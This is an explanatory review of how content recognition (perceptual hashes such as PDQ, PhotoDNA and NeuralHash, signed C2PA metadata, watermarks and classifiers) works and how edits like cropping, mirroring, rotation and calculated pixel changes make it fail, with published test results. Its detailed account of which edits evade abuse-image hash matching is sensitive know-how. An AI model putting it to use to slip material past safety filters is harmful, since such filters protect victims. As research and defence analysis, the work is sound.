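# How simple edits defeat hash matching, watermarks and content classifiers

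## How content is recognised and what an edit changes

Content recognition is the automatic identification of images, sound, video and text by software, usually when someone uploads a file or wants to know where it came from. Social networks, messaging services, search engines and AI companies rely on it because they handle far more material than staff could inspect. Files often change as people share them. A phone may shrink a photograph before sending it, a website may convert a video to another format, or a user may crop out a caption. Software that could match only exact copies of the original would miss all of these altered versions, although a person would easily recognise them.

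Recognition serves two purposes. Provenance work tries to establish where an item came from, such as which camera, editing program or AI system. Safety filtering tries to establish whether a platform forbids the item, for instance because it shows the sexual abuse of a child. These questions are independent, since a picture with a perfect record of its origin may be illegal to possess and plenty of AI-made pictures break no rule. A record of origin can also be valid even if its statements are false. C2PA (2025), an industry coalition that publishes an open standard for such records, explains that a valid record is well-formed, free from tampering and signed by a trusted party. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthID-Image*, their account of Google DeepMind's image watermark, that even a reliable detector of AI images would typically not show which system had made a given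 one.

### Four means of recognition

Platforms detect known harmful material mainly by computing a hash, a short code derived from the file, for each upload and checking it against a list. An analyst confirms once that a picture is abusive, and a specialist body adds its hash to the list. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain keep such lists for child abuse material, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism keeps one for terrorist content, and StopNCII keeps one for intimate images reported by victims. *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (Farid, 2021) presents the method as a way to limit redistribution at a time when neither human moderators nor AI could contend with the spread of harmful content.

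*Squint Hard Enough*, by Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, notes that lists of codes spare platforms from storing and exchanging the illegal files themselves. A match may lead to human review, a closed account or a report to the police. The organisations that hold the lists require platforms by contract to keep them secret, because a leaked list would help people evade the scan and might let them partly reconstruct the original pictures. Some of the hash programs are also confidential. Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, only under a confidentiality agreement, whereas Meta published its own program, PDQ, in 2019.

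Signed metadata works without a central list of content. Under the C2PA standard, the camera or program that makes a file attaches a record, called Content Credentials, containing statements such as "created" or "edited", and signs it with a private key that only the signer holds. One compulsory statement, the hard binding, ties the record to the content with a cryptographic hash. Anyone can verify the record by recomputing the hash, comparing it with the recorded one, and checking the signer's certificate against a public trust list. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) notes that the binding holds only while the file's bytes stay the same. A resize, a screenshot or a platform's upload system will strip or invalidate the record. C2PA therefore also allows a soft binding, a watermark or fingerprint that a verifier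 can use to find the lost record in a repository.

A watermark is a pattern embedded in the content itself. An encoder adds it by slightly altering pixels, sound samples or word choices, and a decoder, usually with a secret key, later tests for it. The operator keeps the key and the decoder but doesn't need to store a copy of any item. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with its SynthID watermark. Some watermarks show only that they are present, while others carry a message. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners holds 136 bits, which is enough for an identifier but not for a full history. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards institute NIST, rates text as significantly harder to mark than pictures or sound, because a passage has few places to hide a signal and small changes are noticeable.

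A watermark's developer separately chooses who may run the decoder. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, distinguishes private watermarks, which only a limited group such as the company's own staff can read, from restricted ones that licensed partners can read and public ones that anybody can read. Wider access lets more people check what they see, but it also lets attackers test their edits against the decoder.

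A classifier works without a list or a mark. Its developers train a model on labelled examples to give each new item a score, such as for nudity or for the likelihood that an AI system wrote a text. The operator stores the trained model and compares each score with a cut-off. Of the four means, only a classifier can flag an abusive picture nobody has catalogued, or AI output whose maker never marked it. However, Gowal and colleagues regard detectors of AI content as generally less reliable than methods that establish provenance. The European Union's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) likewise treats detection without prior marking as too immature to meet the quality requirements of EU law.

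### From exact matching to thresholds

The simplest way to match a file against a list is with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which turns any file into 256 bits. Every bit of the file influences every bit of the hash, so changing one pixel flips about half of the 256 bits, as many as would differ between two unrelated files. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes this as the avalanche effect. It suits digital signatures, which need to reveal any change to a file. But a list of forbidden pictures hashed this way can catch exact copies and almost nothing else, because the hash of an altered picture doesn't show how close it is to the original.

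Engineers therefore turned to perceptual hashes, which throw detail away, typically by reducing the picture to a coarse grey version and coding its pattern of light and dark. Similar pictures then get similar codes. A system compares two codes by a distance, often simply the number of bits in which they differ, and declares a match when

d(H(A), H(B)) ≤ t,

where H(A) and H(B) are the codes of the two files, d is the distance between them and t is the threshold.

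The system can now fail to recognise content that it should (a miss, or false negative) or recognise content that it should not (a false match, or false positive). A higher t allows for heavier edits, which reduces misses but increases false matches. Ofcom knows of no perceptual hash that avoids both errors, and says the right setting depends on the context. The consequences of a false match differ considerably between uses. In safety filtering it can bring a stranger's private photograph before a reviewer, while in provenance work it attaches one person's record to another person's picture.

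Watermarks and classifiers have thresholds too. Kazempourradi and colleagues accept a watermark only when at least k of its n bits match the expected message, with k set high enough that random bits would pass at most once in a million tries. For a 100-bit message, k is 74, so the watermark is still detected if an edit corrupts up to 26 bits. This calculation assumes that the bits decoded from an unmarked image behave like fair coin flips. Gowal and colleagues warn that they usually do not, and set their threshold using a held-out set of real images instead.

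The size of the list also matters. If a hash produces one false match in every ten thousand comparisons, a platform that checks an unrelated photograph against a million entries will get about a hundred false matches. At one in ten million, and if the errors are independent, roughly one unrelated photograph in ten will still produce a false match. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore ask for a rate of 10⁻⁷ per comparison or lower from any service that holds millions of items.

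A miss rate means little without the corresponding false-match rate. Even when both are reported, a tester can make a system look better than it is by choosing a different threshold for each kind of edit, as Gowal and colleagues observe. A deployed system must use a single threshold, because its operator cannot know in advance which edit an upload has been through.

### Three classes of edit, and a harder case

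An edit can change the values in a file or where those values sit, and many detectors are far more reliable after the first kind of change than after the second. The *Code of Practice* bases its three classes of ordinary processing on this difference, and providers who sign it commit to making their marks robust against all three.

In-place modifications change values but not positions. Compression, noise and filters do this to images, and voice enhancement does it to audio. The equivalents in text are replacing a word with a synonym or a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet.

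Desynchronising edits move the parts of a picture, recording or text. They include mirroring, cropping, rotating and rescaling pictures, pitch shifting and time stretching sound, and inserting or deleting characters in text. Mirroring a photograph keeps every pixel value, and a viewer may notice nothing odd, but a detector that checks the top left corner against the stored top left corner is now checking what used to be the top right. Adding a word near the start of a passage similarly disrupts any detector that counts positions, because every later word moves along by one.

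The third class is the analogue hole, where someone prints a picture and scans it, plays a recording aloud and records it again, or films a screen. This produces a new file with different values and none of the original's attached metadata. The positions change too, unless the camera was perfectly square to the screen.

The boundaries between these classes of edit are rough. The *Code of Practice* counts a screenshot as an in-place modification, although many screenshots also rescale the picture. It counts paraphrase and translation cycles (into another language and back) as desynchronising edits, although both replace words as well as moving them. The classes make no difference to signed metadata, because any change to the bytes breaks the hard binding. They are a fair but imperfect guide to which edits defeat a perceptual hash. *MONET* (2026), which presents a large image dataset, used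 a common 64-bit hash to find duplicates and describes it as robust to mild recompression, resizing and small overlays, but sensitive to flips, crops and colour shifts, even though a colour shift moves nothing in the picture.

Some edits keep the meaning of content but replace the words, sound or pixels that express it. Translating a text from English into Turkish keeps the message but hardly any of the original words. A second speaker can read out the same script, and a generative model can redraw a picture from scratch to show the same scene. A detector can try to undo the shift caused by a crop or rotation and realign the parts, but a translation leaves nothing to align, so any signal that survives must be in the meaning.

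Good results on one class of edit do not carry over to the next, and published tests have gaps. Gowal and colleagues found that tests of the image watermark Gaussian Shading left out rotations and flips, while tests of another, Stable Signature, left out several types of noise. They add that many tests apply an edit at only one setting, usually a strong one, although a neural network may cope worse with a slight tilt than with a quarter turn.

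### Who makes the edit

The same crop can come from three kinds of actor, and evidence about one of them can mislead about the others.

Platforms and devices automatically compress, rescale and convert files, with no intent to evade detection. They do so in much the same way for everyone, so engineers can collect samples and train detectors to withstand these changes. Casual evaders are ordinary users who try to get a blocked picture through with whatever editing tools their phone offers. *SynthID-Image* covers both groups with one set of 30 basic edits, chosen because anyone can apply them on a phone or in a social media app, or because software applies them automatically. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), a study of how to harden perceptual hashes, starts from the similar case of a user who downloads an image, modifies it and uploads it again to escape detection.

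An adaptive adversary studies the detector and may have its code, be able to query it, or build a substitute to practise on. NIST calls a watermark *robust* if it survives innocuous modification, and *secure* if it also withstands deliberate attempts to remove or forge it. Tests of robustness usually report an average over many edits, whereas security depends on the worst edit an attacker can find. Suppose that random everyday edits cause a miss 1% of the time. A platform's own processing would then cause few misses, but someone who can submit a hundred independent variants, and learn the outcome of each, has a 63% chance that at least one gets through.

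Most deployed hash systems were not designed to resist people who deliberately try to evade them. Prokos and colleagues describe a common understanding among engineers that perceptual hashing would not resist adversaries, and explain that operators relied on secrecy and human review to limit the damage. De Geest, De Smet and colleagues find that traditional hashes fall short against deliberately doctored images and some common transformations, so the weakness is not limited to expert attacks. Young and colleagues expect state-level attackers to defeat even the best current forms of signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints.

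Laboratory attacks can also overstate the danger. Ofcom cautioned in 2022 that researchers had shown their exploits in research settings, and that there was little evidence of how well these would scale against real services. Conversely, a good score on everyday edits does not prove that a system is secure. Kazempourradi and colleagues state that their tests measure whether a watermark survives ordinary distribution, not whether it is secure against a motivated adversary.

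### Sameness of meaning and sameness of features

People consider two items the same when they show or say the same thing, even if a photograph has been mirrored or a threat translated. Detectors measure quantities such as the brightness of a region, the frequency of certain words or how closely a string of bits matches, and these correspond only loosely to meaning. The builders of such systems still rely on human judgement to decide which edits should count. At Google, human raters decided how strong each test edit could be before it damaged the content of the picture.

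A hash can match pictures of different things and fail to match pictures of the same thing. Ofcom explains that two very different pictures of one hamburger should not match, while two very similar pictures of different hamburgers may. *MONET* reports a real case in which the hash grouped pictures of a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug as duplicates. Their 64-bit codes were only one bit apart because each picture showed a small object on a plain background. The same hash is sensitive to flipping, so it can also miss a flipped copy that a person would easily recognise.

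An obvious remedy is to compare pictures by something closer to their meaning. Large neural networks can turn a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects what the picture shows more than how its pixels are arranged. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that general-purpose embeddings help when an edit has badly distorted a picture's geometry, but risk matching different photographs of the same object. That is a serious fault when tracing provenance, because two tourists' photographs of the same tower from the same spot could match even though they have different origins.

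## Laboratory tests of perceptual hashes

To test a perceptual hash, researchers edit copies of pictures and count how many still fall within the threshold of their originals. They also compare unrelated pictures and count the false matches. Most published work concerns four programs. PhotoDNA and PDQ run on large platforms, and pHash is an older open-source program. Apple built the fourth, NeuralHash, in 2021 to find known abuse images among users' iCloud photos. The company withdrew that plan after privacy protests, but NeuralHash remains on its devices.

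### How a picture becomes a hash

Meta released PDQ when the company was still called Facebook. In *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), the company credits pHash with much of the inspiration, although Facebook engineers wrote PDQ from scratch.

PDQ first shrinks the picture and removes its colour, which leaves a 64 × 64 grid of brightness values. Averaging neighbouring pixels along the way discards fine detail. The program then applies a discrete cosine transform, a calculation that measures how strongly the grid resembles each of a series of wave patterns. For a pattern with u half-waves across and v half-waves down, the strength is (apart from a scaling factor)

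C(u,v) = Σ p(x,y) · cos(π(2x+1)u/128) · cos(π(2y+1)v/128),

where p(x,y) is the brightness in column x and row y, and the sum runs over the whole grid. PDQ keeps a 16 × 16 block of the coarsest patterns and takes the median of their 256 strengths. Each strength above the median becomes a 1 and each of the others a 0. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of the 256 bits, and PDQ's developers recommend treating a distance of 30 bits or less as a match. pHash works in nearly the same way, but starts from a 32 × 32 grid and ends with 64 bits.

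A small example shows why some edits preserve a hash and others change it. McKeown (2025), in *Beyond Hamming Distance*, describes a simpler hash that compares each pixel of a shrunken picture with its neighbour. Suppose a row of five pixels has brightness 12, 30, 25, 60 and 80, and the hash records 1 wherever the right-hand neighbour is brighter and 0 otherwise. The row gives 1011. Adding 20 to every pixel doesn't change the comparisons, so the brightened row also gives 1011. Mirroring turns the row into 80, 60, 25, 30, 12, which gives 0010. This differs from the original in two of the four bits, as an unrelated row would on average. Cropping can change the hash as much. If a user cuts off the first pixel and the software stretches the other four back to five, the row becomes roughly 30, 26, 43, 65, 80, which gives 0111, also two bits away from the original.

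The mirrored code still contains all the information in the original. Reversing 0010 and inverting every bit gives the original 1011. A distance computed position by position does not reflect this relationship.

Mirroring has a similar effect on PDQ. A wave pattern with an even number of half-waves across is symmetrical about the middle of the picture, so mirroring leaves its strength unchanged. With an odd number, the strength changes sign but keeps its size. Since the median is usually close to zero, a change of sign usually flips the bit, so mirroring flips about half of the 256 bits. Because this change is predictable, software can compute the hashes of mirrored and rotated versions from the same transform, according to the documentation of *pdqhash 0.1.1*, an independent version of the program. Hashing all eight orientations therefore takes little extra computation.

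Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA's algorithm. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) sets out its probable steps from the available information. The program shrinks the picture to a 26 × 26 greyscale grid and divides it into 36 overlapping blocks. For each block, it separately adds up the rises and falls in brightness, horizontally and vertically. This gives four values per block and 144 in all, each between 0 and 255. Users generally compare two hashes by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, so a PhotoDNA threshold of 150 is a distance, not a number of bits. Steinebach found nothing in the design to compensate for mirroring or rotation, but he mentions a June 2023 Microsoft note announcing an update that deals with both.

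NeuralHash replaces these hand-written steps with a neural network, and a further calculation reduces the network's output to 96 bits. When McKeown pasted the same image into one corner of many pictures, he could see which bits of pHash and PDQ responded to that corner, but he found no such pattern in NeuralHash.

### Tests from 2019 to 2024

The Australian Federal Police tested PDQ within months of its release. The test, reported in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), used 225,887 images from ten child abuse investigations and is one of the few public tests on the material these systems are meant to catch. At the recommended threshold of 30, PDQ matched 99.96% of copies converted to another file format. It also performed well on copies with a short caption and on previews 256 pixels wide. It missed just over half of the copies with an opaque police logo in one corner, a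 quarter as large as the picture's shorter side.

Cropping and rotation were worse for PDQ. Removing less than 5% of a picture pushed the distance between hashes past 30, and removing about 20% made the hashes look almost random. Performance also fell sharply once a picture was tilted by more than about five degrees. Dalins and colleagues suggest treating both edits as adversarial, and on that basis call PDQ robust to ordinary changes. This is generous to PDQ, because people often crop and straighten photographs without trying to evade detection.

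The same team tested Facebook's video hash, which averages features of the frames over time, on 3,366 videos. The hash recognised copies with a lower bitrate, a smaller frame or a different format. Adding a five-second title screen at the start dramatically reduced its performance. This edit desynchronised the copy in time without overwriting any of the original video.

McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, ran a much larger comparison using a million photographs from Flickr. They compared each photograph with 50 others chosen at random to see how far apart the hashes of unrelated pictures are. They then applied seven simple edits to 250,000 of the photographs and measured the distance from each copy to its original. They tested six hashes, but not PhotoDNA, which they could not readily obtain. The table gives the average share of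 bits that changed for three of the six.

| Edit | PDQ | pHash | NeuralHash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Windows thumbnail | 7.2% | 2.5% | 8.1% |
| Small logo in a corner | 10.3% | 12.3% | 5.5% |
| 5% cropped from each side | 32.6% | 16.9% | 6.1% |
| Black border added | 39.5% | 26.6% | 7.6% |
| Mirroring | 49.8% | 49.0% | 28.2% |
| Unrelated picture | 50.0% | 49.0% | 49.7% |

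PDQ's recommended matching threshold is 30 bits, or 11.7% of the hash's length. The average cropped copy differs from its original by nearly three times that much, and a mirrored copy differs as much as an unrelated photograph would. NeuralHash did much better on crops and borders, which suggests that learned hashes have an advantage against casual editing.

To catch half of the cropped copies, an operator would have to raise PDQ's threshold from 30 bits to about 84. Unrelated pairs in this study averaged 128 bits apart with a standard deviation of about 8, so 84 is more than five standard deviations below the average. That threshold would be safe for comparing a few thousand pictures. But if the distances follow a normal curve, a list of a million entries would produce a false match for roughly one unrelated upload in twenty. The true rate could be higher, since the closest pair among the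 50 million random comparisons was only 10 bits apart.

Adding a border makes a copy's hash less like the original's and more like those of other pictures with the same border. McKeown and Buchanan found that the pHash codes of two unrelated pictures differed in 49% of bits on average, but in only 43% once both pictures had the same black border.

Steinebach measured the same trade-off for PhotoDNA. To make the test difficult, he used 2,000 photographs of a group of cheerleaders in similar poses, reduced to 400 pixels on the longer side. He then compressed them, resized them and cropped between one and 19 rows and columns from the top left. The table shows the share of edited copies that PhotoDNA missed and the share of originals that falsely matched another picture in the set.

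| Threshold | Missed after heavy compression | Missed after cropping 9 rows and columns | Missed after cropping 19 | False matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 1.3% | 83.6% | 100% | 0% |
| 175 | 0.5% | 44.1% | 100% | 0% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 14.5% | 99.95% | 0% |
| 225 | 0.1% | 3.9% | 99.3% | 0.3% |
| 250 | 0% | 1.2% | 94.6% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 0% | 0.1% | 61.7% | 0.6% |

Steinebach considers a threshold between 150 and 175 a good compromise, at which about 99% of compressed or resized copies still match. No threshold in the table works well for the larger crop, even though that crop removes less than 5% of the longer side. He adds that a service checking billions of images against a bigger list may need a lower threshold, which would miss more copies.

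His second experiment shows how much such figures depend on the test pictures. He again cropped nine rows and columns, this time from 40,000 varied photographs, most of them 640 pixels long. By his counts, about 5% of these copies had a distance above 175, compared with 44% of the smaller cheerleader pictures. Nine rows and columns make up a smaller share of a larger photograph.

### Robust within limits

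By 2024 several teams had also shown that software could defeat these hashes by making small, calculated changes to a picture's pixels. In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) objected that earlier attacks had caused too much visible damage and used too many attempts. They limited their own attacks to about 5,000 attempts per picture and capped the average change to its pixels. An attack succeeded only if it changed at least 30% of the hash's bits. On 100 photographs, the best attack succeeded 1% of the time against PDQ, 28% against NeuralHash and 92% against PhotoDNA. They conclude that the three hashes are notably robust, which is hard to reconcile with the result for PhotoDNA.

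The number of attempts explains part of the disagreement with earlier work. Madden and colleagues cite a previous attack that beat PDQ for 73% of pictures under a similar cap on distortion, but needed up to eight million attempts. Few evaders could send a platform that many queries unnoticed, but PDQ is public, so they could run the attempts on their own computers.

Madden and colleagues' 30% cut-off for success matters more, because a platform using PDQ's recommended threshold loses the match once 12% of the bits have changed. Their strongest attack changed at least 10% of PDQ's bits in 64% of pictures, and at least 20% in 10% of pictures. Its success rate at the recommended threshold is therefore between 10% and 64%, not the 1% found with the 30% cut-off.

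The cap on distortion also excludes the edits that do most harm in the other studies. Distortion is measured pixel by pixel, so a mirrored or tilted photograph scores as hugely different even though a viewer sees the same scene. When the team lifted the cap and tried ordinary edits on 1,000 photographs, rotation by a random angle changed at least 30% of the hash bits for every picture with PDQ and PhotoDNA, and for 96% with NeuralHash. Darkening the corners did the same to 94% of pictures with PhotoDNA, 57% with NeuralHash and 44% with PDQ. The paper's finding of robustness applies to small, calculated changes within a tight distortion cap, and the results for ordinary edits in its appendix are consistent with the earlier tests.

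PhotoDNA may have done poorly partly because of how distance was measured. Madden and colleagues counted changed bits, whereas most users of PhotoDNA compare its 144 values as numbers. If one of those values rises from 127 to 128, all eight of its bits flip, but the Euclidean distance barely changes. This probably helps explain why resizing changed at least 20% of PhotoDNA's bits for 55% of their pictures, even though Steinebach found that resizing caused almost no misses.

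### Results since 2025

pHash and PDQ fail to match mirrored images mostly because of how their hashes are compared. McKeown changed only how he measured the distance between hashes. His method arranges the bits in a grid, compares the odd and even columns separately and keeps the smaller distance, then does the same for the rows. A mirrored copy agrees with its original on the even columns, so its distance from the original is now clearly smaller than that of an unrelated picture.

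McKeown scored each hashing method by the chance that an edited copy lies closer to its original than an unrelated picture does, with 0.5 meaning no better than a coin toss. For mirrored pictures, the alternative distance raised PDQ's score from 0.515 to 1.000 and pHash's from 0.496 to 0.987. A platform could adopt it without rehashing its list, although comparisons take about one and a half times as long and the platform would need to choose a new threshold. The alternative distance hardly helps with other geometric edits. Even with it, PDQ scored only about 0.526 when McKeown cropped a quarter of the picture from the top and left, and 0.532 when he rotated it by 15 degrees. NeuralHash scored 0.996 and 0.988 on the same two edits with the ordinary distance.

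Developers who only need to remove duplicates have begun to add learned methods. *MONET* first removed about 21.6 million duplicates by comparing web addresses and pHash codes. SSCD, a neural network trained to detect copies, then found 5.22 million more, including crops and flips. *MONET* used a threshold at which SSCD's developers report 90% precision, meaning that about one match in ten is wrong. This error rate is acceptable when a false match removes only one training image.

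*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a paper by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, is mainly about false matches. Without using attack software, they hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and compared them all with one another. They did the same with pictures containing no people. NeuralHash gave identical codes to 12 pairs of clearly different faces. With PhotoDNA they found one false match at a threshold of 150 and 32 at a threshold of 175, where Steinebach had found none. Neither hash produced false matches among the pictures without people.

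The explanation is that portraits look alike. If most pictures have a bright oval in the middle, many bits of the hash will usually take the same value, and they will tend to change together. For 30 of NeuralHash's 96 bits, more than 65% of the faces had the same value. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculate that NeuralHash distinguishes faces only as well as an ideal code of about 31 bits would. For PhotoDNA, which stores 1,152 bits, the equivalent is about 34 bits at the stricter threshold and 29 at the looser one. Blurring makes the portraits even more alike, and heavy blur raised the number of false matches in NeuralHash from 12 to 270.

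Some 200,000 pictures make about 20 billion pairs, so a single false match among them is a very low rate per comparison, but even a low rate adds up on a long list. The authors estimate that among a million such portraits, 0.005% would falsely match another at a threshold of 150 and 0.16% at 175. Among a hundred million, 0.51% and 16.1% would. These projections assume a list made up of celebrity portraits, and a real list is more varied. The European Commission has given a far lower figure for PhotoDNA's false positives, no more than one in 50 billion. The authors trace that figure to a 2019 report by Farid, PhotoDNA's co-developer, in which he does not explain how he reached it.

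Apple reproduced the NeuralHash results. Its system had further safeguards, and its engineers have said that it would flag an account only after finding about 30 matching pictures.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also tested for misses, using 4,629 of the celebrity photographs that duplicated or closely resembled another and should have matched. NeuralHash missed 64.7% of them in a test that required identical codes, although Apple's documents also allow for near matches. PhotoDNA missed 24.1% at a threshold of 150 and 17.8% at 175, far more than the roughly 1% Steinebach found for compressed copies. Much of the gap probably comes from how the two studies defined a copy. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel expected photographs of one person in very close poses to match, while Steinebach counted a match between two photographs from the same series as an error.

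*Double Down on Defense* (August 2026) presents DualShield, a defence that strengthens learned hashes without retraining them. Before a picture is published, the platform adds a faint pattern that moves its hash away from the edge of the matching region. When someone later uploads a possible copy, the platform adds random noise to both pictures many times and takes a majority vote over the comparisons. Across eight learned hashes, DualShield cut the success rate of attackers who knew the whole system from 98.6% to 11.8%, and that of attackers without access to the hash's internals from 20.6% to 1.3%.

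The vote also allows a mathematical guarantee. If the added noise has standard deviation σ, and at least a share p of the noisy comparisons (more than half) indicates a match, then no change to the uploaded picture smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can undo the match, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change here is again a pixel-by-pixel distance. The average R was about 0.3, much smaller than the changes the hashes often withstood in the tests, and the guarantee does not extend to crops or rotations. For some hashes, protection against attackers made ordinary edits more damaging. SSCD's misses after common edits rose from 0.5% to 23.6%, mainly because of cropping and rotation, and NeuralHash's rose from zero to 7.7%. The faint pattern also has to be in the picture before anyone copies it. A news agency could arrange that for its own photographs, but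 an abuse image already in circulation will not contain it.

### The tester's choices

NeuralHash's results vary widely between tests. In the DualShield experiments, it missed no ordinarily edited copies before the defence was added. But when Madden and colleagues rotated pictures by a random angle, at least 30% of the hash bits changed for 96% of the pictures. Each team chose its own edits and its own cut-off for a match. Averaging results over several edits also gives each edit equal weight, although real users crop and forward pictures far more often than they turn them upside down. None of these studies measured how often people make each edit.

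Nearly all of these tests also applied one edit at a time, apart from the recompression when a program saves the file. A picture shared in several messaging groups may carry a caption, a border and the traces of two screenshots, and separate error rates for each change do not measure their combined effect. Learned fingerprints raise the same difficulty in provenance work, where Kazempourradi and colleagues benchmarked them as soft bindings in 2026.

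Outside researchers cannot copy the settings of a working PhotoDNA system because Microsoft does not disclose its distance measure or thresholds. They also rarely have abuse material to test on. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold such material for help in testing on it, but had received no positive response when they submitted their paper.

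## Laboratory tests of image, audio and video watermarks

A perceptual hash is computed from whatever a picture already contains, whereas the designer of a watermark chooses both the signal and the detector, and can try to choose a signal that stays readable after a crop or a flip. Researchers test this by marking a few thousand pictures or recordings, editing them, and measuring the share that the detector still recognises at a fixed false-match rate. This share is the detection rate, and the rest are misses.

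### How a watermark is written and read

One long-established method adds a faint pattern. A secret key generates a random series of +1s and −1s, with one value wᵢ for each pixel. The encoder moves each pixel's brightness xᵢ up or down by a small amount α, depending on the sign of wᵢ. The detector multiplies every pixel it receives by the matching key value and adds up the n products:

s = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ + αwᵢ) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + αn.

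Since wᵢ² is always 1, every marked pixel adds α to the score. The picture's content mostly cancels out because the key's signs are random. For example, the brightness of a 512 × 512 pixel picture might vary by about 50 levels around its average, which the detector subtracts. A mark of one level would then add about 262,000 to the score, while the content would typically add or subtract about 26,000. The detector can therefore find a change too faint for a viewer to notice.

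In most newer systems the encoder and decoder are neural networks that developers train together. The formula that Gowal and colleagues give for SynthID is, in slightly simplified form,

minimise E[ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked)] subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here f is the encoder, g the decoder and τ an edit drawn at random from a list. The function ℓ penalises decoding errors, E is the average over pictures and edits, and the last condition limits the visible change d to ε. This trains the networks to handle the listed edits on average, but does not guarantee that the mark will survive an unlisted edit or the worst setting of a listed one. A larger ε makes the mark more robust but easier to see, and a longer message makes it more fragile.

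A third method works only for AI-made pictures. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Tree-Ring, a 2023 scheme, places a pattern of rings in the frequencies of that starting noise. The detector runs the generator's steps backwards to estimate the noise, then checks it for the rings. Such a mark shapes the picture from the start and need not reduce its quality, but detecting it is slow, and each generator needs its own version. Google chose an encoder that marks finished pictures so that one system could cover all its present and future models.

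### What happens when the signal moves

Suppose the key has only seven values, +1 +1 +1 −1 −1 +1 −1, and ignore the picture's content. With α = 1, an unedited mark scores 7. If noise reverses one value, the score falls to 5, still well above zero. Mirroring reverses the order of the values, and the score drops to −1. Moving each value one place to the right, and the last to the front, also gives −1. In both cases the mark is still in the picture at full strength, but the detector multiplies most of its values by the wrong part of the key.

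*What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) makes the same distinction for neural networks. Geometric edits displace the reference that the decoder uses to read a mark, without necessarily weakening the mark itself. A decoder that loses this reference gets about half the bits right, the same as random guessing. *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026) tests watermark decoders on mirrored and tilted pictures. After mirroring, some decoders still read at least 99.9% of the bits, and most others read about 50%. One decoder read every bit of a mirrored picture but only 52% when the picture was also tilted by five degrees. *MT-Mark* (2025) reports that an older scheme, MBRS, read cropped pictures perfectly but did no better than chance after mirroring or rescaling. Its decoder had apparently learned to depend on spatial patterns from training.

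The most common remedy is to include geometric edits in the training list. Another is to let the decoder try several alignments. The decoder in *Beyond Bit Matching* can read a picture both ways round and keep the better match, while *IRIS* (2026), a scheme for diffusion images, searches through a set of possible angles. Each extra attempt gives an unmarked picture another chance to match by accident. If one attempt has a false-match rate of one in a million, 360 attempts can raise it to about one in 2,800. *IRIS* accounts for this by running the same search on unmarked pictures when it sets its threshold.

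*Where is the Watermark?* (2025) describes a detector that examines a picture block by block and searches for the right alignment by brute force. The detector found the watermark in more than 90% of marked pictures after up to 30% of their area was cropped, and in between 76% and 91% after half was cropped. Its false-match rate was about 1%, which would be far too high for a service that checks millions of uploads.

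Designers can also add a second signal solely to show how the picture has moved. *WARP*, a large comparison of image watermarks by Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026), describes a scheme called MaXsive that puts an X-shaped template in the starting noise. The detector uses the X to correct the picture's geometry and then reads the mark from a separate channel.

A symmetrical mark can avoid some of this work. Tree-Ring's rings look the same after a rotation, but *IRIS* points out that a fixed pattern like this is also easier for a forger to copy into another picture. Symmetry under one edit also does not help with others. Abud and colleagues cite earlier work in which shifting a picture by several pixels was enough to lose a Tree-Ring mark.

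Only some of these remedies help pictures already in circulation. An operator can update a decoder at any time to check both orientations, and this will work on pictures published years ago, but a synchronisation template has to be in the picture from the start. Gowal and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from running SynthID. They can keep updating the decoder, but they must still support every version of the encoder they have ever used.

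### Comparisons of image watermarks

Until 2024, developers tended to test their own schemes on a few edits, and each group measured success differently. *WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common test with 26 edits and attacks, three sets of 5,000 pictures and a false-match rate of 0.1%. It tested one scheme from each of three families: StegaStamp, which uses an encoder and decoder; Tree-Ring; and Stable Signature, which retrains the last stage of an image generator so that all its output carries a mark. When a generative model regenerated the pictures, detection of StegaStamp declined little, whereas Stable Signature failed completely. Tree-Ring was also vulnerable, although an earlier study had found it robust. The geometric edits were rotation, cropping and erasing a patch, and did not include mirroring.

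Abud and colleagues tested 32 schemes against 34 edits and attacks in 2026, at a stricter false-match rate of 0.01%. No scheme survived all 34, but many recent ones withstood moderate compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops. Among the ordinary edits, rotation by an angle other than a right angle did the most damage, even to schemes that withstood compression, noise and moderate cropping well. Schemes with a synchronisation signal did noticeably better.

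For the 24 schemes that add a message to a finished picture, average detection across nearly all the edits and attacks rose from 59% at 299 × 299 pixels to 73% at about 2,000 × 1,300. Most decoders shrink a large picture before reading it, which averages out much of the fine-grained damage. The schemes ranked almost the same at both sizes, so a test on small pictures can still show which scheme is better, but it may underestimate detection rates for the larger pictures that people share.

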